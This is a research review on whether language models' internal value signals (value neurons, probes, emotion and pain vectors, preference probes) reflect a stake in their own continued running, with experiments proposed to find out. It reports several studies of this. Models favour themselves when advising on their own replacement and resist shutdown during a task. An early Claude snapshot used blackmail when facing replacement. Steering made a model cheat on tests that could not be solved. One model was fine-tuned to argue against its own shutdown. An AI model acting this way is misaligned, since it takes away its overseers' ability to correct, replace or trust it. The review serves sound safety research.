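### Reading the estimate from the policy itself

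POISE, a method from Choi and colleagues, estimates value from the policy's own activations, so it needs no separate critic. A linear regression computes the estimate from the average activations over the last tokens of the problem, the average over the last tokens of the reasoning, and measures of how uncertain the model was about each next token.

POISE samples two answers per problem and uses the activations from each answer to set the other's baseline, the number that training subtracts from the reward. A baseline that depended on the answer being scored would bias the update. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the full method scored 50.1, a version that used each answer's own activations scored 40.7, and PPO with a full-sized critic scored 49.3.

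In the main experiments, which covered 17 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects, POISE did slightly better than two methods without critics.

| Model | RLOO | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.4 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 49.9 |

The regression was often as accurate as a separately trained critic, and it also worked on GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because only the regression had access to a finished attempt.

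So a language model's activations contain enough information to estimate its chance of success. But POISE uses them to produce an estimate for the problem as a whole. Its training target is the success rate of other answers to the same problem, which doesn't depend on how many tokens the current answer has left. To predict that target, the regression doesn't need information about how long the model will keep running, even if the activations contain it.

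### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked where in the network this information is. They used temporal differences to train a small probe on the activations of one layer at a time. Training pushed the probe's estimate at each token towards its estimate at the next token, and its last estimate towards the final reward.

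Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs in order of weight, starting with the smallest. Each input is a single coordinate of the layer's activations, which they call a neuron. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the neurons as with all of them. They named the remaining ones value neurons, by analogy with cells in animal brains that respond to the value of a stimulus.

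Next they zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter model while it worked through MATH500, a set of competition math problems. The model's normal accuracy was 75.2%. The table gives averages over separate tests on layers 2 to 5.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% | −54.9 |
| Random neurons | 74.6% | −0.6 |
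| Neurons that a next-token probe relied on | 76.4% | +1.2 |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% | −3.6 |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% | −9.4 |

Removing value neurons from layer 2 greatly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems but had little effect on factual recall. Accuracy fell by 38.2 points on MATH500 and by 40.2 points on a set of school mathematics problems, while it changed by +3.6 and −3.0 points on two sets of questions about well-known and obscure facts.

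Xu and colleagues present these removals as preliminary rather than conclusive causal evidence. They warn that a probe trained on different sampled answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large, which can affect a network's performance for unrelated reasons. They tested four kinds of unusual coordinate in layer 2, where the largest loss on MATH500 was 9.4 points, but did not repeat this in other layers. They tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters and tasks with a clear reward.

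Answer length could also explain the contrast with factual recall. A recall question needs only a short answer, while a mathematics solution can run to thousands of tokens, so slight damage at each token has more chances to derail it. In layer 5, the removal cut accuracy on MATH500 to 1.2%, so low that the model may no longer have been producing usable solutions. A recall test in that layer, or a test on long texts that need no reasoning, would help distinguish a loss of value information from general damage.

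The value neurons also predicted success only modestly well before the model began to write. Across four models and two benchmarks, their AUC averaged 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons did. Once the answer was complete, the value neurons' AUC was mostly above 0.8.

Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created these neurons. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of value neurons in a model before reinforcement learning with those in two versions trained by different methods. The overlap implies that about 44% of the original model's top neurons were also selected in each trained version, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

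Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, reached a similar conclusion by training language models in a maze designed to carry no emotional associations. The direction that separated rewarded from punished runs was already present before training, and steering the models toward its negative end made them refuse, express uncertainty and backtrack needlessly. Han et al. interpret this direction as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals, and do not claim that the model experiences anything. Such an estimate need not track whether the system keeps running, since a shutdown after a completed task could be consistent with everything going well.

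The second half of the reward subsystem consists of dopamine neurons, named after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. Xu and colleagues split each solution into paragraphs and estimated the value at each boundary by having the model finish the solution several times from there. The change in value from one boundary to the next is the temporal-difference error. A second probe predicted these errors, again from a small share of the neurons. In the plotted examples, the activation of one neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

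Using the probe's predictions to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each point gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% for the best alternative. But the signal is weak. Even among changes in value larger than 0.3, the correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across the layers of one model.

### A forerunner in Llama 3

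Two years earlier, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had found similar signals in Llama 3 70B. They described a simple game in the prompt, in which two successive choices of left or right led to a reward, and let the model play 30 rounds with the history in its context, without training it on any reward. A Q-learning algorithm fitted the model's choices better than one that used only immediate rewards.

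Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a feature in block 34 of an 80-block language model. The feature's activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of Q-learning. Switching off this feature made the model play worse, while switching off an unrelated feature did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

In a second task, the model predicted the moves of an agent crossing a grid. Each step gave a reward of −1, except the step that reached the goal, which gave +1 and ended the episode. Some features had a correlation of 0.75 or more with the temporal-difference error, and others tracked the action values. Those values rise as the end of the episode approaches. Without discounting, a position eight steps from the goal is worth −7 + 1 = −6, and a position one step away is worth 1. A feature that tracks the action values is most active just before the episode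 ends, which is also when the Ninja agent's critic gives its highest estimate.

In a third task, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk on a network of 15 named points and predicted the next point. Features again resembled temporal-difference quantities, this time for the successor representation, which lists how often each point will be visited, giving later visits less weight. A feature that looks like a reward-prediction error may therefore be one case of a more general signal for predicting what comes next.

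Adding up the successor representation's expected visits to every point gives the expected discounted number of steps still to come, which is a continuation feature whenever the process can end. The walk in this experiment had no terminal state, so this total was the same everywhere and the data cannot show whether Llama represents it. A walk in which some points end the sequence would be a simple test and would need no reward.

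### Success in this run, or an easy task

A probe that predicts success may only be detecting which tasks are easy. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved the first task in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these success rates gets an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, yet it cannot distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

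One study collected repeated attempts at the same tasks by the same models to control for task difficulty. Early in a run, existing monitors had a within-task AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55, and probes on the model's activations were also weak. Predictions were better later in the run and for weaker agents.

The value neurons should depend on difficulty. Before the first token, every attempt at a problem starts from the same state, so the correct value is the model's success rate on that problem. But to measure the risk of being stopped from such an estimate, researchers have to compare the same task with and without that risk. Otherwise, if shutdown notices appeared mostly in hard tasks, a probe that detected only difficulty would seem to detect shutdown.

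### When stopping would change the estimate

If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, a correct answer earns 1 whether it takes 200 tokens or 2,000, so running longer helps only if the extra steps improve the chance of success. Any discounting favours finishing sooner. Xu and colleagues trained their value probe with a discount factor of 0.99999 per token and allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens. A certain success 16,000 tokens away would have a value of about 0.85.

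Being stopped early is another matter, because it forfeits the reward. If p is the chance of success when nothing interrupts the task, and q is the chance of being stopped before the end, then

V = (1 − q) × p

With p at 0.8 and q at 0.25, the value is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. An accurate critic for a long task should therefore give a lower estimate when a shutdown is likely. The lower estimate would reflect only the instrumental value of continuing to run.

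As in other tasks, the critic will learn this only if stopping varies in training and something in the input predicts it. If a quarter of all runs crash without warning, the accurate estimate is 0.6 in every run. If instead half the runs show a low-disk warning and half of those crash, the accurate estimate is 0.4 with the warning and 0.8 without it.

Length limits are a common form of early stopping in ordinary training. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested language models in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has 15 steps to buy a product that matches a description. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged a reward of 0.29, while a related seven-billion-parameter model averaged 0.51, partly because the larger model often browsed until it ran out of steps and earned nothing. An accurate value estimate should fall steeply when an agent reaches the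 fourteenth step without having chosen a product.

Luo and colleagues found that a linear classifier on these models' activations could usually identify which of two products had the higher value. They measured the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging the rewards, so a tendency to run out of steps would lower the result. But they did not test whether the activations tracked the number of steps left. A researcher could test this by keeping the page and the candidate products the same and changing only the step limit stated in the prompt.

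Even if a model clearly responded to a step limit, that would not show how it treats shutdown. It could learn that few steps remain near the fifteenth step without connecting this to a message that someone is about to turn it off.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the threat of shutdown while measuring a language model's value estimate. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a study of preferences in language models, includes a suitable way to vary the threat. In one of its games, the model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown, with its length given in the prompt on a scale from 0 to 10. The model answers with a single digit, so the game measures its choices and not its internal estimates.

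Researchers could use a value probe in the same game. The shutdown doesn't reduce the score, so an accurate estimate of the points from choosing 3 is 3, however long the shutdown lasts. If the estimate fell as the shutdown got longer, it might include a value for continued operation itself, or a predicted loss of points from the shutdown in later rounds. Telling the model that the game ends after this choice would make the second explanation less likely.

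For an agent with a longer task, the test could use a programming problem that the agent solves 80% of the time. The table gives the correct value estimates if continuing to run matters only as a means to solving the problem.

| Notice in the prompt | Work not yet graded | Work graded, nothing left to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% chance that this agent is shut down now | 0.4 | 0 |
| 50% chance that an unrelated server is shut down now | 0.8 | 0 |

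The third row controls for the word "shutdown", which might lower an estimate simply because it appears in reports of failures. As in the two-by-two test for critics, a gap between the first two rows in the last column would suggest that the estimates place value on continued operation itself.

Different ways of reading value would need different precautions. A probe trained on ordinary runs has no shutdowns in its training data, so researchers should first check its estimates against the success rates of runs that they actually stop. A dopamine probe should register the notice as −0.4, the drop from 0.8 to 0.4. With a 25% risk, the drop would be only 0.2, below the 0.3 threshold that Xu and colleagues used.

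A generative critic is the easiest kind to question but perhaps the least informative. Any capable language model can read that there is a 50% chance of shutdown and halve its estimate, but this would show only that it can understand the prompt and do arithmetic. The prompt that Shan and colleagues used also asks for the chance of success "if the model finish the solution", which, taken literally, excludes the possibility of being stopped.

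### Estimates that do not guide the choice

Even if a value estimate fell under threat of shutdown, the model might not act on it. Luo and colleagues compared what they decoded from the activations using probes with what the models did, in tasks that included a five-by-five grid where the agent could see only the neighbouring cells. They classified each decision by whether the probe and the model each identified the better action.

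| | Probe right, model wrong | Probe wrong, model right |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34% to 58% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| WebShop | 40% to 44% | 8% to 13% |

The ranges cover three models. In the grid, the agents often went back and forth between the same cells while the probe identified a better move.

Some of this gap may come from the probe. In the grid, Luo and colleagues defined value by the shortest known route to the goal, and the activations contained a nearly perfect map of the cells seen so far. A trained probe might work out part of the route from that map, in which case the model would hold the information needed to estimate value without computing the estimate. The probe did well even where an obstacle forced a detour, so it was not relying on straight-line distance.

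Their interventions are better evidence on whether the models use the information. Adding the probe's own direction to the activations had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. They then measured how activations naturally differ between better and worse options. Adding that difference instead shifted choices more reliably, especially in later layers. A controller that combined the probe with these additions raised the 32-billion-parameter model's reward in WebShop from 0.36 to 0.45.

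A shutdown study should therefore test these natural differences as well as the probe's own direction.

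## Whether internal features predict shutdown avoidance in language models

Researchers need a sound measure of shutdown avoidance to test whether a feature predicts it. They have used two main kinds of test. In one, a language model advises on whether to replace a system. In the other, it works on a task while a shutdown approaches.

### Advice that changes with the role

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) introduces the Two-role Benchmark for Self-Preservation (TBSP). In each scenario, the model sees test scores for a deployed system and a candidate replacement that does slightly better on average, then recommends keeping the deployed system or switching. It does this once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the candidate, with the same scores. The scenario counts towards the model's self-preservation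 rate if the model recommends keeping the deployed system in the first role and switching in the second.

If the deployed system averages 80% and the candidate 81%, either recommendation is defensible because switching has drawbacks, but a consistent adviser would give the same one in both roles. A model that answered at random would favour its own role in a quarter of scenarios and the other system in another quarter. Migliarini and colleagues found that models very rarely favoured the other system, so random answers do not explain the high rates at which they favoured their own role.

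They tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning, and it exceeded 40% for 13 of the models. Newer versions did not reliably have lower rates. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%. More reasoning usually lowered the rate. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest.

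Adding one sentence to the prompt could also change the result, as tests on two versions of Qwen3-30B showed.

| Added to the prompt | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's utility above your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
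| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's baseline had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, so only its drop to 3.2% is clearly larger than the noise. The version that answers directly was much more stable, and it still showed the bias in nearly a third of scenarios after being explicitly instructed to accept replacement.

A high rate could mean that the model resists replacement when deployed or that it oversells itself as the candidate. To distinguish these, Migliarini and colleagues also asked each model to judge the scores as an outsider. For the models with the highest rates, these outsider verdicts matched the advice they gave as the candidate much better than the advice they gave as the deployed system, which suggests resistance to replacement. But when the gap in scores was small, gpt-oss-20b's outsider verdicts mostly matched its advice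 as the deployed system, so some of its inconsistency came from the candidate role.

A low rate can also have more than one explanation. In a variant with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores. It may have been deferring instead of weighing the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, which looks more like a preference for its own product line than for its own continued operation.

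### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In their 2026 paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested actions instead of advice, using the experiment with mathematics problems described at the start. As the title indicates, they consider it important that the shutdown was due before the model had finished its work.

There are at least four ways to read such behaviour, and they differ on what should make it stop.

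| Reading | What should stop the avoidance |
|---|---|
| The model values its own running as an end | Removing that value; finished work would not be enough |
| The model is trying to complete its work | Letting it finish, or handing the work to another system |
| The instructions conflict | Stating which instruction has priority |
| The model is playing a character | Giving it a different character |

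Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that conflicting instructions might explain the resistance Schlatter and colleagues saw. Clear instructions almost eliminated it in o3 and GPT-5, though not in Grok 4. But an instruction can also override an existing preference. The drop shows that o3 and GPT-5 follow clear instructions about shutdown, but it does not show what they would favour without them.

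TBSP has no unfinished task, so the second reading explains less there. The fourth reading explains more, because the prompt assigns the model a role and its answer doesn't affect the real model. A model that had learned how people defend their jobs could produce the same pattern. Migliarini and colleagues accordingly say their rate measures choices, not the motives behind them.

### What would count as a prediction

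Activations might help to choose between these readings. For a feature to support the claim that a value placed on running predicts avoidance, it has to pass four tests:

- The researchers measured it before the model acted.
- It predicts avoidance in new scenarios better than the prompt alone does.
- It responds to the model's own shutdown more than to the shutdown of other systems.
- It is an estimate of value, and not of danger, mood or topic.

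Before a model writes its first word, a feature can help predict which scenarios have high rates of avoidance, but not which runs of a scenario will end in avoidance, because every run of a scenario starts from the same activations. Once the model has written some reasoning, both the activations and the text differ between runs. If the model has already written that it plans to resist, the text is enough to predict avoidance. A fair test therefore compares the feature's predictions with those of a separate program that reads the same text up to the same point.

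Suppose a model resists shutdown in 22 of 100 runs of one scenario. Someone who knows only the prompt can do no better than give each run a 22% chance of resistance. Now suppose a measurement of the model's internal features halfway through each run splits the runs into two groups of 50, with 20 cases of resistance in one and 2 in the other. That improves the prediction a lot, unless the text generated by that point already gives the same split, in which case the measurement adds nothing.

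Steering experiments can show that adding a direction to the activations changes behaviour at the strength used, which may be well above anything that occurs naturally. They do not show that the direction predicts shutdown avoidance, since most avoidance may have other causes. Conversely, a feature may predict avoidance well only because it accompanies the real cause, and steering with it would then do nothing.

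### Desperation and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports the best-known link between activations and a threatened shutdown. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back to the model and recorded each emotion's characteristic pattern of activations, which they call an emotion vector. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When the researchers raised the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking, and changed nothing else in the prompt, the "afraid" vector rose and the "calm" vector fell.

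In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. From the company's emails, it learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. The released version rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

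This is good evidence that the vectors affect the behaviour, but there is less evidence that they predict it. The "desperate" vector spiked before the act, while the model was reasoning about how little time remained and deciding on blackmail, but by then the text also contained signs of what it would do. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors as an early warning, but doesn't say in its announcement how often a high reading preceded blackmail, or how often one occurred without blackmail following.

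The vector is also not specific to shutdown. It was active while the model read the executive's desperate messages to a colleague, and again in an unrelated coding session when the model was running low on tokens. In tests with programming problems that had no legitimate solution, it rose after each failed attempt, and steering with it made the model cheat more often, even though cheating on these tests does nothing to keep a model running. The vector seems to track pressure in general, including the pressure created by a threat of replacement.

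The results for other emotions also fit poorly with a single drive to continue operating. Moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but stronger steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company. A system choosing whatever best kept it running would not have given up its leverage over the executive this way.

Anthropic describes the vectors as mostly local, meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. In a story, that can be a character's emotion. On this account, Claude is itself a character that the model plays, with reactions learned from human writing. This favours the role-playing reading, but a model playing a character can still send the email.

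A high "desperate" reading might correspond to a low estimate of how well things are going for the model, like the welfare direction that Han and colleagues found. When the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, it usually preferred those that activated vectors for pleasant emotions, and steering with those vectors as it read an option changed its preference. But a preference for running depends on the difference between continuing and stopping, rather than on current prospects. The two are hard to separate in the blackmail scenarios because the model faces bad prospects and imminent replacement at the same time. It would help to test a scenario with the same deadline and leverage in which the assistant learns that a colleague's software will be replaced instead.

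### Fear, pain and threats to the model

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) compared several negative states directly. In 25 open models, the researchers extracted a pain direction from sentences about painful situations and matched controls, along with directions for fear, sadness and negative emotion. They then gave the models short conversations and measured how far the activations moved along each direction just before the model's reply. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average across all conversations.

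| Conversation | Pain | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to shut the model down | +0.23 | +0.70 |
| All kinds of harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 |
| A user who is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 |

Shutdown threats mainly activated the fear direction, which makes sense for something that hasn't happened yet. But that direction responded more to a suffering user than to the average harm aimed at the model, so it is a poor candidate for a feature that represents the model's own continued operation. The pain direction looks more specific to the model itself, but shutdown threats moved it much less than insults or repeated rejection did.

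Even that self-directedness depends on which layer is tested. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compared harm aimed at the assistant with the same harm aimed at a coworker or a user. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, harm to the assistant moved the pain direction most in only 15 of 64 layers, most of them early in the network. Harm to others had a larger effect in most layers from the middle onwards, so testing a single layer could support either conclusion.

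Tagliabue and colleagues also steered three fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models along the pain direction while the models chose between labelled buttons. The steered models pressed buttons described as deleting a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. They did so even when they got nothing in return. The researchers conclude that steering mostly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm.

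In this case, strengthening the model's representation of harm to itself made it more willing to choose its own deletion. This does not fit well with a simple account in which a model protects itself because it represents harm to itself. A monitor that used a high pain reading as a warning of self-preservation could get the direction of the effect wrong.

### Steering a choice between KEEP and STOP

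*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* deals directly with shutdown in a very small model. In each scenario, the model can answer KEEP, which leaves a process running, or STOP, which accepts its shutdown. Half of the shutdown scenarios concern the model itself, and half concern another process. The model receives every scenario twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because small models often favour options with a particular label.

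The study trained a detector on activations from three layers to recognise shutdown scenarios. On scenario types absent from training, it caught 72 of 96 shutdown scenarios and raised false alarms on 8 of 96 others. However, the detector predicts what the prompt is about, not whether the model will choose KEEP. It also puts the model's own shutdown and another process's in the same category. A program that searched the prompt for words such as "retire" and "power off" might do equally well.

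To build the steering direction, the study calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter

score of KEEP − score of STOP

and averaged the result over 24 training scenarios. Pushing against this direction should favour STOP. When the detector fired and the model preferred KEEP, the procedure tried five strengths and used the weakest one that changed the answer. If none worked, it left the model alone.

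The results for the correctly detected scenarios in the final test were as follows, counting each answer order separately.

| Process facing shutdown | Cases | Model preferred KEEP | Steering changed to STOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 68 | 33 (49%) | 2 |
| Another process | 76 | 51 (67%) | 0 |

Steering succeeded in 2 of 84 attempts. In both cases the model had already chosen STOP when the answers were in the other order, so it was probably close to undecided. The procedure never steers a model that already prefers STOP, so the lack of changes from STOP to KEEP is not further evidence that steering is precise.

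The second-to-last column shows that the model chose KEEP more often for another process than for itself, which is the opposite of what we would expect from self-preservation. A preference for leaving things as they are is a simpler explanation, and it matches the tendency of AI agents in *SurvAIval* to oppose removing an ordinary tool. Without the scenarios about other processes, a 49% preference for KEEP could have been mistaken for a wish to keep running.

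The steering direction comes from the gap between two answer scores, so it isn't a value estimate either. It shows how to change the answer but not why the model prefers it.

### Preferences read from activations

Other researchers have looked for the preferences behind such answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models repeated choices between pairs of 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ, so that the chance of choosing x over y is

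P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time. In larger models, one set of utilities explained most of the choices. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from a model's activations as it read each outcome, and in the largest models they explained the choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities.

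Some of the outcomes concerned the AI itself. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to give lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This finding concerns changes to a model's values, not shutdown, and Mazeika and colleagues say it does not indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

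One experiment came close to testing for a value function. It used situations that lead to a good or bad outcome with stated probabilities. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a situation with a 70% chance of the good outcome has a value of 7. Larger models' utilities fit this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. Large models therefore seem to rate some situations by what they lead to. But this test used the models' choices, so it does not show that the probes detect such a value in the activations.

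Two later papers question how much these utilities mean. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. For GPT-5.4 models, the rate of choosing the outcome rose or held steady through all seven versions in only 25% to 74% of comparisons. Reasoning made the models more consistent, but larger size did not reliably help. The criterion is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. The test also apparently left out the self-preservation outcomes because they already came in graded versions. Still, a utility function that fits one set of outcomes well doesn't guarantee sensible preferences about similar outcomes.

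Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a specified outcome if the entry won. Judges who couldn't see the outcome compared entries written for outcomes the model ranked high with entries written for those it ranked low. They chose the entry for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The judges could detect effort, because they chose the entry written when the model was simply urged to do well 76.8% of the time.

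The promised outcomes concerned lives saved and public policies, so a promise of continued operation might work differently. But the result weakens the inference from "the model prefers outcomes in which it survives" to "the model will act to survive". This also applies to TBSP, where the model only gives advice.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, provide the best-controlled preference probe. They had two models choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations at the end of each task's prompt. On tasks left out of training, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. It remained accurate when whole topics were left out. In both models it predicted the utilities better than a similar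 probe trained on a separate text encoder, which represents a task's content without using the model's activations.

They then checked whether the probe followed the model's preferences or only the content of the tasks. In Gemma, the probe normally rated harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics, but it rated them 1.15 points above when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. The text encoder still rated harmful tasks lower under that persona, though the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01. Steering Gemma along the probe's direction, towards one task and away from the other, raised the chance that it chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%. The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen.

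This probe passes the tests that the shutdown studies mostly leave out. It reads the preference before the model starts the task, and it adds information that another reader does not get from the text alone. It also measures how favourably the model represents an option, which is closer to a value estimate than an emotion or a topic is, although its target is fitted preferences rather than expected reward. However, it has no connection to shutdown, since the choices were all between ordinary tasks.

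The change with persona matters for anyone who adapts the method, because a probe fitted to the default assistant might give wrong readings when the same model plays a threatened email assistant. Probes transferred fairly well between characters set up by a prompt, but not at all between the default assistant and a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be a sadist.

### Choices that the text does not explain

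In all these studies, the activations come from text that another reader could also see. Berg and Kaiser (2026) removed that link between activations and visible text in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They used passages about contentment, distress and similar states to build a direction from negative to positive valence (how good or bad a state is). Their models then processed descriptions of two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7, and later chose one to continue in.

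In the main version, the model wrote all the descriptions without steering. The researchers then ran the same text through the model again, steering only while it processed the passages about one zone and switching steering off before the choice. The words were identical in every condition, so the only difference was in the cache, where a model stores intermediate results from earlier text. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, and negative steering made it less likely. The effect was robust in five of seven models and mostly larger than the effect of steering along random directions.

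These choices could be predicted from the steering but not from the text alone, which shows that a state hidden from the text can influence a later choice. In ordinary use, however, nobody adds a hidden state, and the cache's contents follow from the text the model has processed. This experiment does not test whether a naturally occurring state would help predict a choice better than a capable reader of the same text could.

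The effect was not specific to the model itself. Steering passages about visits by a person called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. The steering also changed the model's predictions about someone who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser infer that the hidden state becomes a good or bad quality of the place, which can affect anyone's choice.

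The valence signal is closer to a learned value than a passing emotion would be, because it attaches to an option and lasts until the decision. The base version of OLMo-2-32B already had the valence direction, but its link to choice was nearly absent and developed mainly during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Preference training may thus teach a model to act on a signal that it learned earlier from text.

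OLMo also had a tool that could cancel the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under random steering. The model acted to end a bad state, but it did nothing to extend its own operation. None of the choices in the study involved shutdown, which would also have ended the bad state.

### Models trained to defend their own running

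A detector needs cases where the answer is known. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) provide some in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. The training data are single exchanges in which the assistant argues against shutdown or replacement by citing what would be lost, such as its knowledge of the user and its unfinished work.

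They trained three versions. For the first, another model wrote the responses from a description of the principle. For the second, the responses were rewritten to make the first-person reasons more explicit. The third kept the recommendation to continue but gave ordinary operational reasons instead of personal ones. An automated auditor tested each version in 36 new scenarios of up to eight turns, and a judge rated the transcripts from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. The version with the most explicit personal reasons scored highest.

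A typical high-scoring response is mild. In one scenario, the model runs a university help desk during an account migration, and the user repeatedly asks for a short incident note. The model keeps recommending that it stay available, citing its experience with past problems. The judge scored this response 8 out of 10, although the model neither refused the request nor deceived anyone.

Comparing the second and third versions would be useful for studying internal features. Both recommend continued operation, but only one gives the model personal reasons for it. A feature that merely detects advice to keep a system should be active in both, while a feature for the model's own operation should be stronger in the version with personal reasons. The study did not analyse activations, so it could not test this.

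These versions have drawbacks as test cases. Training on reasoning written by another model strengthened self-preservation but lowered scores on a science test. Training on reasoning rewritten by Qwen preserved more ability but produced weaker self-preservation. A difference in activations between the fine-tuned model and the original might therefore reflect lost ability. Fine-tuning on arguments may also teach a model to produce those arguments without changing any estimate of value. Finding a feature in such a model would show that the detector works on a planted case, but researchers would still have to look for the feature in models not trained this way.

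A direct test could combine these models with the methods of Gilg and colleagues. Researchers would read a candidate feature at the end of each prompt, before the model replies, and use it to predict how often the model resists. They would fit the predictor on some kinds of scenario, such as replacement and migration, and test it on others, such as deactivation. They would then check whether it predicts resistance better than a text encoder given the same prompts.

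The scenarios would need clear instructions and the same controls as the tests proposed for critics and reward models. In some, another system would face shutdown, and in others, no work would be left. The feature tested could be a preference probe or the value neurons of Xu and colleagues. If it predicted resistance even after the work was done, and only when the model itself faced shutdown, that would be the first evidence of a value estimate that counts continued operation as an end in itself and helps predict the model's behavior.
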